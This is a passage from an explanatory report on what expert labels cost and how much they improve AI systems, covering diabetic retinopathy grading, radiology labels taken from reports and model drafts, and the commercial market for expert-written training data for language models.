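|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4,400 | $0.8 million |
| 60 | 8,800 | $1.6 million |
| 120 | 17,600 | $3.2 million |

The last row is unlikely because the busiest grader would have had to work 60 hours a week for eight months to grade 62,508 photographs at two minutes each. Data from England's screening service provide another check. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues describe a London programme whose 40 graders each work between two and 24 hours a week and together handled 1.2 million images in two years. That works out to between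 25 and 300 seconds per image, including second and third opinions.

At 30 to 60 seconds per grade, each of the 128,175 photographs cost $6 to $13 to label, compared with at most 18 cents for an ImageNet picture. The test sets needed another 80,000 to 90,000 grades, which would add about a sixth to the cost.

### How accuracy rose with the number of photographs

Gulshan and colleagues retrained the network on random samples of the training photographs and measured its specificity each time at a sensitivity of 97%. *Technical and imaging factors influencing performance of deep learning systems* (Yip, Lim and colleagues, 2020) tabulates the results but presents the percentages as plain specificity. In the original paper, each percentage is relative to the specificity reached with all the training photographs, so a score of 100% does not mean that the network raised no false alarms.

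The last column below estimates the false alarms. It assumes that the fully trained network's specificity was 93.4%, as on the American test set.

| Training photographs | Relative specificity | False alarms per 100 non-referable photographs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 207 | 38% | 65 |
| 2,073 | 61% | 43 |
| 10,369 | 77% | 28 |
| 20,739 | 86% | 20 |
| 31,109 | 91% | 15 |
| 41,479 | 98% | 8 |
| 62,218 | 96% | 10 |
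| 82,958 | 100% | 7 |
| 103,698 | 100% | 7 |

The first tenfold increase in photographs cuts the estimated false alarms by a third, and the second cuts them by more than half. False alarms keep falling until about 41,000 photographs, then level off. Gulshan and colleagues put the plateau at about 60,000 photographs, about 17,000 of them referable. The plateau may start earlier, because the results beyond 50,000 vary by a few points without a trend.

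A second experiment varied the number of grades per photograph. Extra grades on the training photographs made almost no difference. But the researchers also used a set of graded photographs, called the tuning set, to choose settings and measure progress. Using one grade for each tuning photograph instead of an average of 4.5 lowered measured performance by 36%. If both results hold, the team could have trained on 62,000 photographs with one grade each and kept every grade on the 24,360 tuning photographs. That would have taken about 172,000 grades, a third of what it collected.

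Retinal screening is one of the better cases for the strong claim about datasets. With 2,073 training photographs, the network's estimated specificity is about 57%, no better than the earlier system's, although the tests differ. Yip and colleagues compared networks of different ages on photographs from Singapore's screening programme, using AUC, the chance that a network rates a random referable case above a random non-referable one. VGGNet, from 2014, scored 0.938, and the newer ResNet and DenseNet scored 0.936 and 0.941. Given the same labels, a few years of progress in network design made hardly any difference. However, none of these networks is older than AlexNet, so the comparison leaves out the biggest change in method.

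### Similar accuracy with a quarter of the photographs

A Finnish team came close to Google's accuracy with far fewer labels. In *Deep Learning Fundus Image Analysis for Diabetic Retinopathy and Macular Edema Grading*, Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues (2019) used a similar network, also pretrained on ImageNet. The results below are from each team's own main test set.

| | Gulshan | Sahlsten |
|---|---|---|
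| Photographs for training and tuning | 118,419 | 28,512 |
| Referable photographs among them | 33,246 | 12,538 |
| AUC | 0.991 | 0.987 |
| Specificity at about 90% sensitivity | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| Specificity at about 97% sensitivity | 93.4% | 89.3% |

The two networks differ most at the sensitivity a screening service would want, where the Finnish network raised about 11 false alarms per 100 non-referable photographs and Google's raised seven. Still, the Finnish network's specificity of 89.3% is 96% of Google's, and Google's own curve implies only about 88% of Google's specificity for a training set of this size.

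Part of the difference comes from sharper pictures. Google had shrunk its photographs to 299 by 299 pixels, so small that a microaneurysm may cover less than one pixel. Sahlsten and colleagues tried several sizes, and the AUC rose from 0.970 at Google's size to 0.987 at 2,095 by 2,095 pixels with no extra labels. The plateau at 60,000 photographs may therefore be partly due to the small pictures. Training at the largest size took about 40 days. Combining six networks trained at 512 by 512 pixels gave an AUC of 0.984 in about a quarter of the time.

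Sahlsten and colleagues also credit their image preparation, which cropped each picture tightly around the retina, and their balance of cases. Referable disease appeared in 44% of their photographs, compared with 28% of Google's. This balance may have helped, because they had 24% as many photographs as Google but 38% as many showing referable disease. They did not test either explanation separately.

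The test was also easier in some ways. All the photographs were taken with one camera model after drops had widened the patients' pupils, and the team left out any photograph on which its graders disagreed. On Messidor, an outside collection, the AUC fell to 0.967, whereas Google's network had scored 0.990 on the larger Messidor-2. The comparison is rough because the labels differ, but it suggests that the Finnish result depended partly on the team's own test set.

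In a study from Shanghai, *Automatic Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Retinal Fundus Photographs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained on only 7,935 photographs and reached an AUC of 0.99 on 800 photographs from Messidor-2. They used the same picture size as Google, so resolution can't explain the result. Two rounds of grading took about 38,500 readings, 7% of Google's total. The team had discarded more than half of its original 19,233 photographs, including those that were blurred or showed other diseases, and 60% of the remainder were referable. The number of labels needed seems to depend heavily on the choice of photographs.

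### When specialists disagree

Ophthalmologists mostly agree about healthy eyes. On the American test set, all eight ophthalmologists gave the same answer for 86% of the non-referable photographs but only 20% of the referable ones. When individual graders saw the same training photograph twice, their two answers matched 94% of the time.

More photographs do not solve this problem. If most doctors overlook a kind of faint lesion, a network trained on their grades learns to overlook it too, and the omission counts as correct on a test set graded the same way. Majority voting has the same weakness here as it had among ImageNet's crowdworkers. In *Feasibility and patient acceptability of a novel artificial intelligence-based screening model*, Keel, Lee and colleagues (2018) passed each of 66,790 photographs from one ophthalmologist to the next until three gave the same grade, but three doctors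 can still make the same mistake.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how many cases a majority vote misses. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs independently, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Each specialist alone had caught between 74% and 82% of the cases that the consensus rated moderate or worse, and their majority vote caught 88%. The vote missed 25 of the 210 cases, and in 22 of those the majority had seen no disease.

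A separate panel of three ophthalmologists graded the same photographs. Of the 193 differences between its majority vote and the consensus, 36% came from missed microaneurysms, 20% from confusion over dust and other artefacts, and 16% from mistaking microaneurysms for bleeds or the reverse.

The specialists who reached the consensus had also given the first grades it corrected, so it is not an independent standard. One persuasive colleague could have swayed the others. But many corrections concerned visible details that a second look can settle, and the specialists also agreed on more precise boundaries between grades.

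Discussion is too expensive for a large training set. Krause and colleagues had 1.6 million photographs, most of which came with grades from the screening service. One new grade per photograph would cost about $5 million, at one minute per grade and $183 an hour. They used the existing grades for training and held discussions only for a tuning set of 3,737 photographs, or 0.22% of the total. Three independent grades for each of those would cost about $34,000, plus the cost of the time spent in discussion.

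The AUC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.942 for Google's 2016 model to 0.986. Krause and colleagues credit the small tuning set, but they also used far more training photographs, a newer network and larger pictures, which alone raised the AUC to 0.960. The consensus grades were more clearly useful for measuring performance. Larger pictures seemed to improve detection of mild or worse disease by only about 1% when judged by majority vote, but they raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when judged by the consensus. A team relying on majority votes might have dismissed a real improvement as too small to matter.

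### Pretrained retinal models

Hospitals have far more retinal photographs than grades, which makes self-supervised learning attractive. RETFound, a model from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, learned from about 904,000 unlabelled photographs, according to *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026). It learned by filling in hidden patches of each picture. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model* estimates that the final training run cost over $10,000, about as much as 55 hours of a specialist's time at $183 an hour. A smaller successor, RETFound-Green, used only 75,000 public images.

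Estimates of how many labels this saves are vague. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* says that a retinal model of this kind matched ordinary supervised training with "far fewer labels". *A systematic review of vision and vision-language foundation models in ophthalmology* reports that RETFound performed well with half of the labelled data. Halving the labels would be valuable at $6 to $13 per photograph, but SimCLRv2 reduced the number of labels needed on ImageNet by much more.

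Models may not need to be pretrained specifically on retinal images. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) compared models at detecting diabetic swelling of the central retina. Pretrained models averaged an AUC of 0.995, compared with 0.927 for models trained from scratch. A small general-purpose network was the most accurate, at 99.2%, just ahead of a version of RETFound with 11 times as many weights. RETFound did best at the harder task of assigning one of the five grades, but its accuracy was only 71%.

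Retinal pretraining may help most when examples are very scarce. *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection* (2026) trained models on healthy retinal scans and tested whether they could spot abnormal ones. With 0.5% of the training scans, RETFound, which was pretrained on retinal images, did best, at an AUC of 0.766. With all of the scans, a network pretrained on ImageNet did best, at 0.921. These were cross-sectional scans, not photographs, and 0.766 is too low for screening, so the experiment does not show that a clinic could screen patients with a model trained on a handful of examples.

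### Performance in real clinics

Google's system has screened more than 600,000 people in southern India. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked its results for a random sample of 4,537 patients. For severe or proliferative disease, its sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded the few cases it missed as moderate, so those patients were still referred. The sample excluded photographs that the three graders could not agree on, which probably inflated these figures.

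Picture quality was a bigger difficulty. The system rejected 20.9% of the photographs as unreadable for retinopathy, while human graders rejected 13.1%. Among patients over 60, the system rejected about a third of the photographs. Each rejection led to a referral, so blurred pictures took up specialists' time even when the eye was healthy.

Commercial systems vary widely in accuracy. Rudnicka and colleagues ran eight of them on the 1.2 million London images, none of which the companies had used for training. Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and the systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy. According to calculations in Retinal Physician, the best system would spare human graders 77% of screening visits across England, and the worst only 26%.

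The spread was wider still in Indian public clinics, where *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificities from 14% to 96%. The system with the highest specificity detected only 68.3% of cases. Gulshan and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that photographs from new clinics might bring further gains even after adding more similar photographs had stopped helping.

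*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* points out that most studies still measure whether a system agrees with graders, not whether patients keep their sight. One randomised trial measured a change in care. *Retinal Physician* reports that every young person offered automated screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist.

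## Radiology labels taken from reports and from models

A radiologist writes a report on almost every scan a hospital takes, so an expert has already looked at most of the scans in its archive. *Merlin Plus* (Bassi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of CT scans alone at more than 300 million a year worldwide. (A CT scan is a stack of X-ray cross-sections that form a three-dimensional picture.) But the reports are prose written for other doctors, and training a model requires a fixed answer, such as a yes or no for each disease or an outline of the tumour. Privacy rules also keep many scans inside the hospital that took them.

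Outlines are especially scarce because someone has to mark the organ or tumour in every cross-section where it appears. *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025) describes AbdomenAtlas 1.1 as by far the largest public collection of CT scans with such outlines. The collection has 9,262 scans, about 0.01% of the number taken in the United States each year.

### Reading labels out of reports

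In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health released ChestX-ray14, with 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients and labels for 14 conditions. In 2019 Stanford released CheXpert, with 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. Reading each X-ray for one minute would have taken radiologists 5,600 hours and cost about $1 million at 2025 wages. Both teams instead used software to extract labels from the reports that radiologists had already written.

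The software looked for the name of a condition or one of its synonyms, then applied hand-written rules to the words around it. "Large effusion" counted as a yes and "no evidence of effusion" as a no. CheXpert's version also had an "uncertain" label for phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumonia".

The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner later examined samples of ChestX-ray14's images and found that, for most conditions, the share of positive labels that matched the image was 10% to 30% lower than the published figure. Many images labelled as a collapsed lung showed patients who already had a chest drain, the treatment for it, so a network could score well by learning to detect the drain.

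Even a perfect reading of the report can give the wrong label for the image. The 2021 paper *VisualCheXbert* found that radiologists who labelled CheXpert reports often disagreed with radiologists who labelled the matching X-rays. The doctor who wrote the report may have known the patient's history and may have left out an old finding that no longer mattered.

Language models now extract labels from reports with far fewer hand-written rules. *LEAVS* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to record seven types of abnormality in nine abdominal organs, along with how certain and how urgent each finding is. Bassi and colleagues cite an accuracy of 96% for a language model that extracts tumour details from reports. That figure measures how accurately the model reads the text, so it doesn't show whether another radiologist would see the same thing in the image.

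### Seventeen radiologists check the labels

In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) had radiologists check labels extracted from reports against the X-rays. GPT-4o listed the abnormal findings in 13,735 chest X-ray reports, and a smaller model sorted them into 12 conditions. The researchers chose 1,000 cases and recruited 17 chest radiologists from four countries. Three radiologists reviewed each case, seeing the X-ray and the suggested labels but not the report, and chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree".

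At least two of the three radiologists chose "Agree All" in only 381 of the 1,000 cases. The other 619 are not all mistakes by the language model, because Wei and colleagues counted "Agree Mostly" as disagreement after finding that the radiologists had not used the two answers consistently. They had also picked many cases with several conditions, an average of 2.2 per case, and one doubtful label was enough for the whole set to be rejected. If radiologists judged each label independently and never objected to a missing one, a 38% acceptance rate for whole sets would mean about 61% for single labels.

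Like the retinal graders, the radiologists disagreed with one another. Wei and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.622 for the verdicts on whole sets. For most single conditions it was between 0.74 and 0.81, but only 0.484 for airspace opacity, a patch of lung that looks too white. All of these figures somewhat overstate agreement, because they compare each radiologist with a majority that includes that radiologist's own vote.

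The finished benchmark, REVEAL-CXR, has 200 cases, chosen from the 381 to favour rarer and multiple conditions. The project needed 3,000 readings to produce them. At one minute per reading and $183 an hour, those readings would take 50 hours and cost $9,200, or $46 per case. Keeping all 381 would have lowered the cost to $24 per case. Wei and colleagues expect checking suggested labels to be quicker than labelling from scratch, but they do not report a measurement.

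### What 2,100 expert hours bought

Labels that explain a diagnosis take much more work to produce. In *S-Chain*, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wanted to train models that can show the evidence for a dementia diagnosis. Three doctors selected cross-sections from brain scans, drew boxes around the relevant regions, described what they saw, graded it on standard scales and agreed on the result. Linguists with basic medical training then helped extend the text to 16 languages.

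The project took about 2,100 hours of expert labour for 12,000 images, or 10.5 minutes each. At an American radiologist's wage, that labour would have cost $385,000, or $32 per image, compared with an estimated $6 to $13 for each of Google's retinal photographs. The actual cost may have been much lower, because wages differ between countries and between doctors and linguists.

The dataset is also less varied than its size suggests, because all the images come from 64 patients, an average of nearly 190 each, and neighbouring cross-sections of one brain look much alike. The test set has 1,542 images from only nine patients. Even so, Le-Duc and colleagues found that models trained on the doctors' explanations did better than models trained on explanations by GPT-4.1.

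### Correcting a model's outlines

As with photographs of everyday objects, annotators can save time by correcting a model's outlines instead of drawing their own. Bassi and colleagues used this method to add 1,153 tumour outlines in nine organs to a public collection of Stanford CT scans. They trained their first model without any outlines, using the number, size and location of tumours recorded in radiology reports. Software adjusted the model's outlines to fit the reports, and radiologists corrected those that had needed the most adjustment. They then retrained the model and repeated the cycle.

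In one timed test, a radiologist outlined 20 scans both by hand and from draft outlines, alternating which method came first. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews similar tests, including XpertLoop's, a project that also retrains its model on experts' corrections.

| What the annotator outlined | By hand | From a draft | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours up to 2 cm (Bassi) | 16 minutes | 3 minutes | 81% |
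| Larger tumours (Bassi) | 52 minutes | 18 minutes | 65% |
| Hearts (RootPainter3D) | 7 minutes | 2 minutes | 71% |
| Kidneys (XpertLoop) | not given | not given | up to 90% |
| Tumours (XpertLoop) | not given | not given | up to 48% |

Each row is based on one annotator, and another might work quite differently. The last three rows also measure only the best phase of a project. The heart figures come from the last ten of 933 scans, and XpertLoop's come from correcting the drafts of an already optimised model. Neither includes the slower corrections that improved the model. Sporring estimates that XpertLoop saves $5.63 per examination on tumours, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of $7.26 to a saving of $26.09, so it may save no money.

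At Bassi's speeds, 1,153 outlines would take 58 to 346 hours starting from drafts, depending on the mix of tumour sizes, and 307 to 999 hours by hand. Wages would come to $11,000 to $63,000 with drafts and $56,000 to $183,000 by hand.

A much larger claim comes from Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AbdomenAtlas-8K*, who report speeding up the work by a factor of 533. They ran three models on 8,448 CT scans and ranked the scans by how uncertain the models were and how much they disagreed. A senior radiologist needed to correct only about 400. The saving is a calculation from assumed speeds:

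by hand: 8,000 scans × 8 organs × 60 minutes = 64,000 hours

from drafts: 400 scans × 15 minutes = 100 hours

This reduces human work by a factor of 640. A factor of 32 comes from correcting faster, and a factor of 20 from leaving 95% of the scans alone. The published factor of 533 is 1,600 working weeks divided by three weeks that include computing time.

Qu and colleagues assume 60 minutes per organ, the top of the 30-to-60-minute range in the study they cite. Their calculation also leaves out the time two junior radiologists spent reviewing the whole collection afterwards, when they changed 55 scans. At a minute per scan, one pass through the collection would take 141 hours, longer than the corrections took. If that pass is included and each organ takes 30 minutes, the saving falls to a factor of about 130. Annotators of earlier public datasets had also already drawn some of the outlines.

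A 130-fold saving in time would still be large, but it applies to healthy-looking organs with a predictable shape and position, and tumours are harder to label. Qu and colleagues' models marked kidney tumours in 37 of 392 scans that contained no tumours. An annotator has to examine and reject each false mark, which could use up much of the time saved.

Drafts can also influence the person correcting them. For *WORD* (2021), a dataset of abdominal organs, a cancer specialist drew every outline by hand because the researchers feared that drafts would sway decisions where an organ's edge is faint. Such decisions are common for the tumours in *Merlin Plus*, where two radiologists' outlines had an average Dice score of 53%. Dice is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes, so a perfect match scores 100%. When experts differ this much, an annotator may accept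 a draft that they would not have drawn themselves.

### Projecting outlines from CT scans onto X-rays

Organs are hard to outline on a chest X-ray because the image flattens the body, so the heart hides part of the lung and the ribs cross both. *RadGenome-Anatomy* (Ye, Meng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting with CT scans, where the organs are still separate. Software traces imaginary rays through the scan and adds up the density of the tissue along each one, which gives the brightness of one pixel in a simulated X-ray. If the ray meets any part of the heart, that pixel is also included in the heart's outline.

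Projecting 210 structures from the front and the side in 25,692 CT studies produced 10.8 million outlines. Once the structures in a CT scan are outlined, their projections need no further drawing. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which radiologists took 8 to 15 minutes to trace an X-ray by hand. At that speed, tracing the 51,386 simulated X-rays would take 6,900 to 12,800 hours, and probably longer with 210 structures to trace.

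This is an estimate of avoided work, since nobody timed the two methods side by side. It also leaves out the work of producing the CT outlines. A model first drew them for an earlier dataset, and the method assumes that people review and refine them. If the model misplaces the edge of the liver, the projection reproduces the error exactly.

### Choosing which scans to label

A hospital could also label fewer scans by using active learning, which Hamarneh (2025) describes as identifying the most informative or uncertain cases and asking people to label those.

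In *Generative Active Learning for Label-Efficient Pan-Organ Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested EvoDiff, a method for choosing which images to label, on ultrasound images of six organs. EvoDiff generates artificial images that should be informative for the classifier, then finds the real, unlabelled images most like them. Experts label only the real images. Across 48 combinations of dataset and labelling budget, EvoDiff was more accurate than every other selection method tested in 43 and second in the other five.

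The researchers estimate that EvoDiff reduces annotation work by 24% to 84% compared with choosing images at random, for the same accuracy. Six radiologists took part in the study, but the range comes from a model of annotation effort, not from timing two complete projects. The researchers also started with labels for a tenth of the images and had to train the generator before it could choose more images to label.

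XpertLoop's best rule for choosing what to label combined the model's uncertainty with the size of the organ or tumour, and reached good results in fewer rounds than random choice. Uncertainty alone is less dependable, and Sporring reports that it sometimes did worse than random choice. XpertLoop also used results on the test set to decide when to stop. A real project would have to label a test set first to do this, and using the test set this way inflates the final score.

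### What additional labels add

None of these projects measured how accuracy changes with the number of labelled scans as fully as Google did for retinal photographs. The ultrasound study comes closest, with training sets that used from 5% to 100% of the labels. EvoDiff approached the accuracy of full labelling with substantially fewer labels, so the last images labelled added little. However, all the networks in that comparison were pretrained on ImageNet, so it can't show whether pretraining was the reason.

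Bassi and colleagues provide better evidence on the related question of how far cheap labels from reports can replace expensive tumour outlines. They compared a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels from about 25,000 reports, a model trained only on tumour outlines, and a model trained on both reports and outlines. The table gives F1 scores for five of the nine organs. F1 combines the share of tumours that a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

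| Tumours in the | Report labels | Outlines | Reports and outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spleen | 58 | 72 | 82 |
| Bladder | 46 | 72 | 82 |
| Gallbladder | 47 | 64 | 80 |
| Adrenal glands | 63 | 82 | 89 |
| Oesophagus | 44 | 40 | 46 |

Models trained on no more than 1,153 outlines scored higher than models trained on labels from 25,000 reports for four of the five organs, probably because an outline shows the model where to look. Adding the reports to the outlines raised the score by another 6 to 16 points. Reports therefore seem to improve what a model can learn from a small number of careful labels, as captions and unlabelled pictures did for photographs. The oesophagus figures are very uncertain because there were only 20 positive scans.

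*AbdomenAtlas-8K* supports the claim that good data can matter more than a new network design, at least for organs. Qu and colleagues trained four designs on their public scans and the same four on a private collection from Johns Hopkins Hospital, then tested them all on Johns Hopkins scans. The choice of design mattered a great deal with the private collection, where average Dice scores ranged from 78.6% to 87.6%, compared with 86.5% to 87.3% with the public one. On a stricter measure of how well the edges matched, though, three of the four designs did worse when trained on the public scans.

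### How a model's mistakes reach the test set

A test can't reveal a mistake that is in both the training and the test labels, as with the lesions that most retinal graders overlook. Several of these datasets could have this problem. The validation outlines in *RadGenome-Anatomy* come from the same projections as its training outlines, so only a test on real X-rays with experts' outlines, which Ye and colleagues ran separately, can reveal shared mistakes. *AbdomenAtlas-8K* sets aside 2,448 scans for testing, but its senior radiologist corrected only about 5% of the collection. Qu and colleagues themselves criticise TotalSegmentator on similar grounds, arguing that because a model called nnU-Net drew most of that dataset's outlines, nnU-Net has an unfair advantage when researchers use the dataset to compare designs.

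Having several experts check each case does not fully solve the problem if they all see the same suggestion. For *AMPLIFAI* (Kulkarni, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 590 liver scans, two doctors outlined each case separately, but both saw a model's draft. They may agree because they are right or because neither changed the draft. The researchers prepared the hidden test set the same way. REVEAL-CXR has a subtler weakness because it includes only cases in which at least two radiologists accepted the language model's whole list, which excludes the cases where the model was most clearly wrong.

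*A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* divides the work more safely, using a model's drafts only for the 14 patients in the training set. Two experienced radiologists outlined the tumours of the eight test patients from scratch and settled their differences by discussion. At the speeds in *Merlin Plus*, two radiologists would need 173 hours to outline larger tumours in 100 test scans by hand, compared with 60 hours if they started from drafts. Working by hand would raise the cost of the test set from about $11,000 to about $32,000.

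## The market for expert-written data to train language models

Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, but their developers still pay people to write and judge training material. Predicting the next word teaches a model grammar, facts and styles of writing, but it does not reliably teach the model to do what a user asks, because the most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer. When researchers at OpenAI asked GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, what a list in some computer code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options. When they asked for a story in French about a frog that travels through time, it produced ideas for other stories.

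### Written answers and rankings

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows requests. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (requests to the model), and GPT-3 learned to reproduce them.
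2. For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings.
3. The language model answered 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. This last step is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, and it needed no new human labels.

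Ranking makes good use of a contractor's time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs in which one answer beats another, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The 33,000 prompts therefore gave between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. For each pair, the reward model gives both answers a score, r, and its error is

error = −ln σ(r of the better answer − r of the worse answer)

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) converts the difference into a probability. If the better answer scores one point more, the reward model is giving a 73% chance that the contractor would prefer it, and the error is 0.31. If it scores one point less, the error is 1.31.

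A modest amount of human work improved a language model's answers to users' requests more than a hundredfold increase in its size. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. InstructGPT's extra training took less than 2% of the computation that GPT-3 had needed.

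Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two collections of existing labelled language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Both versions did slightly worse than the one trained only on the contractors' written answers, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to them nearly 80% of the time. The older collections consisted largely of tasks that are easy to score, such as classifying text or answering factual questions. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, which was mostly help with writing and brainstorming. With the same starting model, training on thousands of examples that suited customers' needs worked better than training on a million that didn't. The training method mattered too, since adding the rankings and reward training improved on the written answers alone.

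Two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one judge, to limit costs. Contractors who had produced no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, so the model had not simply learned the tastes of 40 people. But contractors were instructed to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged even on simple questions.

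### Rubrics and tasks with automatic checks

A ranking records which answer a person liked, but a persuasive answer can be wrong. By 2025 developers were worried that chatbots trained on rankings sounded clever but were not reliable enough for real work, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of an American report. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run code and check the result. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers began paying professionals to write tests for this kind of work.

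A rubric is a list of separate conditions that a good answer should meet. For a contract review, one condition might be that the answer finds the clause allowing the supplier to raise prices, and another that it gives the correct notice period. An answer that meets 15 of 20 equally weighted conditions scores 75%, and training can use that score as the reward. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that some rubrics have 40 or 50 conditions and a few have more than 100. ExpertEval, from the Chinese data company UniPat, has 3,213 medical, financial and legal cases with an average of about 22 conditions each, or about 70,000 conditions in total.

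Developers now also buy complete tasks for a model to practise. Each comes with a simulated workplace, called an environment, and a checker that determines whether the model has succeeded. Entering invoices into an expenses system is a simple example, because the checker only has to compare amounts and dates. A task based on a manager's message, such as "I want to see someone in Shanghai next week, please arrange it", is much harder to build. The supplier has to create a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system that contain the necessary clues and respond to whatever the model does. They must all reset before the next attempt. Some suppliers buy the internal records of bankrupt companies to make these workplaces realistic.

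The checker in a finished task of this kind can grade any number of attempts, whereas a ranking covers only the answers the contractor saw. A mistake in the checker therefore affects every attempt. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and found substantial problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined.

The best available figure for what these tasks achieve comes from Mercor, which sells them. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 tasks and used them to train Qwen3.5, an open Chinese model. The model's first-try success rate on a separate test of 480 tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%, or one percentage point for every 172 training tasks. If each training task took five hours at $85 an hour, wages would come to about $73,000 per point and $820,000 for the whole set, excluding the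 cost of the software. Mercor designed both the training and the test, and two measurements are too few to show how quickly the gains shrink.

Prices per item are far higher than any in the history of image labelling. People in the industry told 硅星人Pro that Chinese model developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for some records of how a person used an application, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete record of a piece of office work. An ImageNet picture cost an estimated 18 cents at most. One training team said that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples were enough to make a model quite capable in a specialised field. At $150 to $440 each, 10,000 examples would cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million.

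Buyers have become stricter as these bills have grown. Some now test a supplier's data by training a model with and without it, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. Suppliers also have to keep finding new subjects, because a developer that has bought 100,000 examples can rework them into 300,000 and has no reason to buy the same material again.

### Mercor and its rivals

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a recruitment service that used AI to interview engineers. It switched to finding professionals who could produce training data after AI developers kept asking for them. Financial documents seen by The Information show gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the 2026 figure, or $559 million, came from companies that build general-purpose AI models. Mercor has told investors that its main customers include OpenAI,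 Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the newer companies Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Mercor passes on about two thirds of its gross revenue to its contractors. Their share for the half-year would be about $410 million. Data Phoenix put their average pay in late 2025 at $85 an hour. At that rate, $410 million would buy 4.8 million hours of work, about 53 times the estimated labour behind all of ImageNet's labels.

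In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced the deal in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), where he wrote that the company had more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". By Mercor's own count, around 30,000 people work on its platform in a typical week, so most of the five million can't be regular workers.

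Two older companies, Surge AI and Scale AI, were larger than Mercor until recently. Surge took in about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to a *Forbes* interview with its founder, Edwin Chen, who said it had been profitable almost from the start. Scale reportedly took in $870 million that year. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Other customers then reportedly stopped working with Scale, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that some of their business went to Mercor. Handshake AI, another competitor, recruits students and graduates as well as experienced professionals.

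Mercor depends heavily on a few customers, any of which could build its own network of experts. Mercor reportedly forecasts that AI start-ups and large companies will together bring it more revenue than model developers by 2028, and that model developers' share will fall below a third by 2030.

*Forbes* reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories also spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. Two entrepreneurs in the business gave *Forbes* the estimate, which they had heard from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers every kind of data labelling, with no separate figure for practice tasks.

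The few figures for individual companies are much smaller. Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter, says that Chinese laboratories provided about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, so that share was at most about $12 million. AfterQuery, a smaller company, receives at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. If the $500 million total is right, most of it must go to other suppliers.

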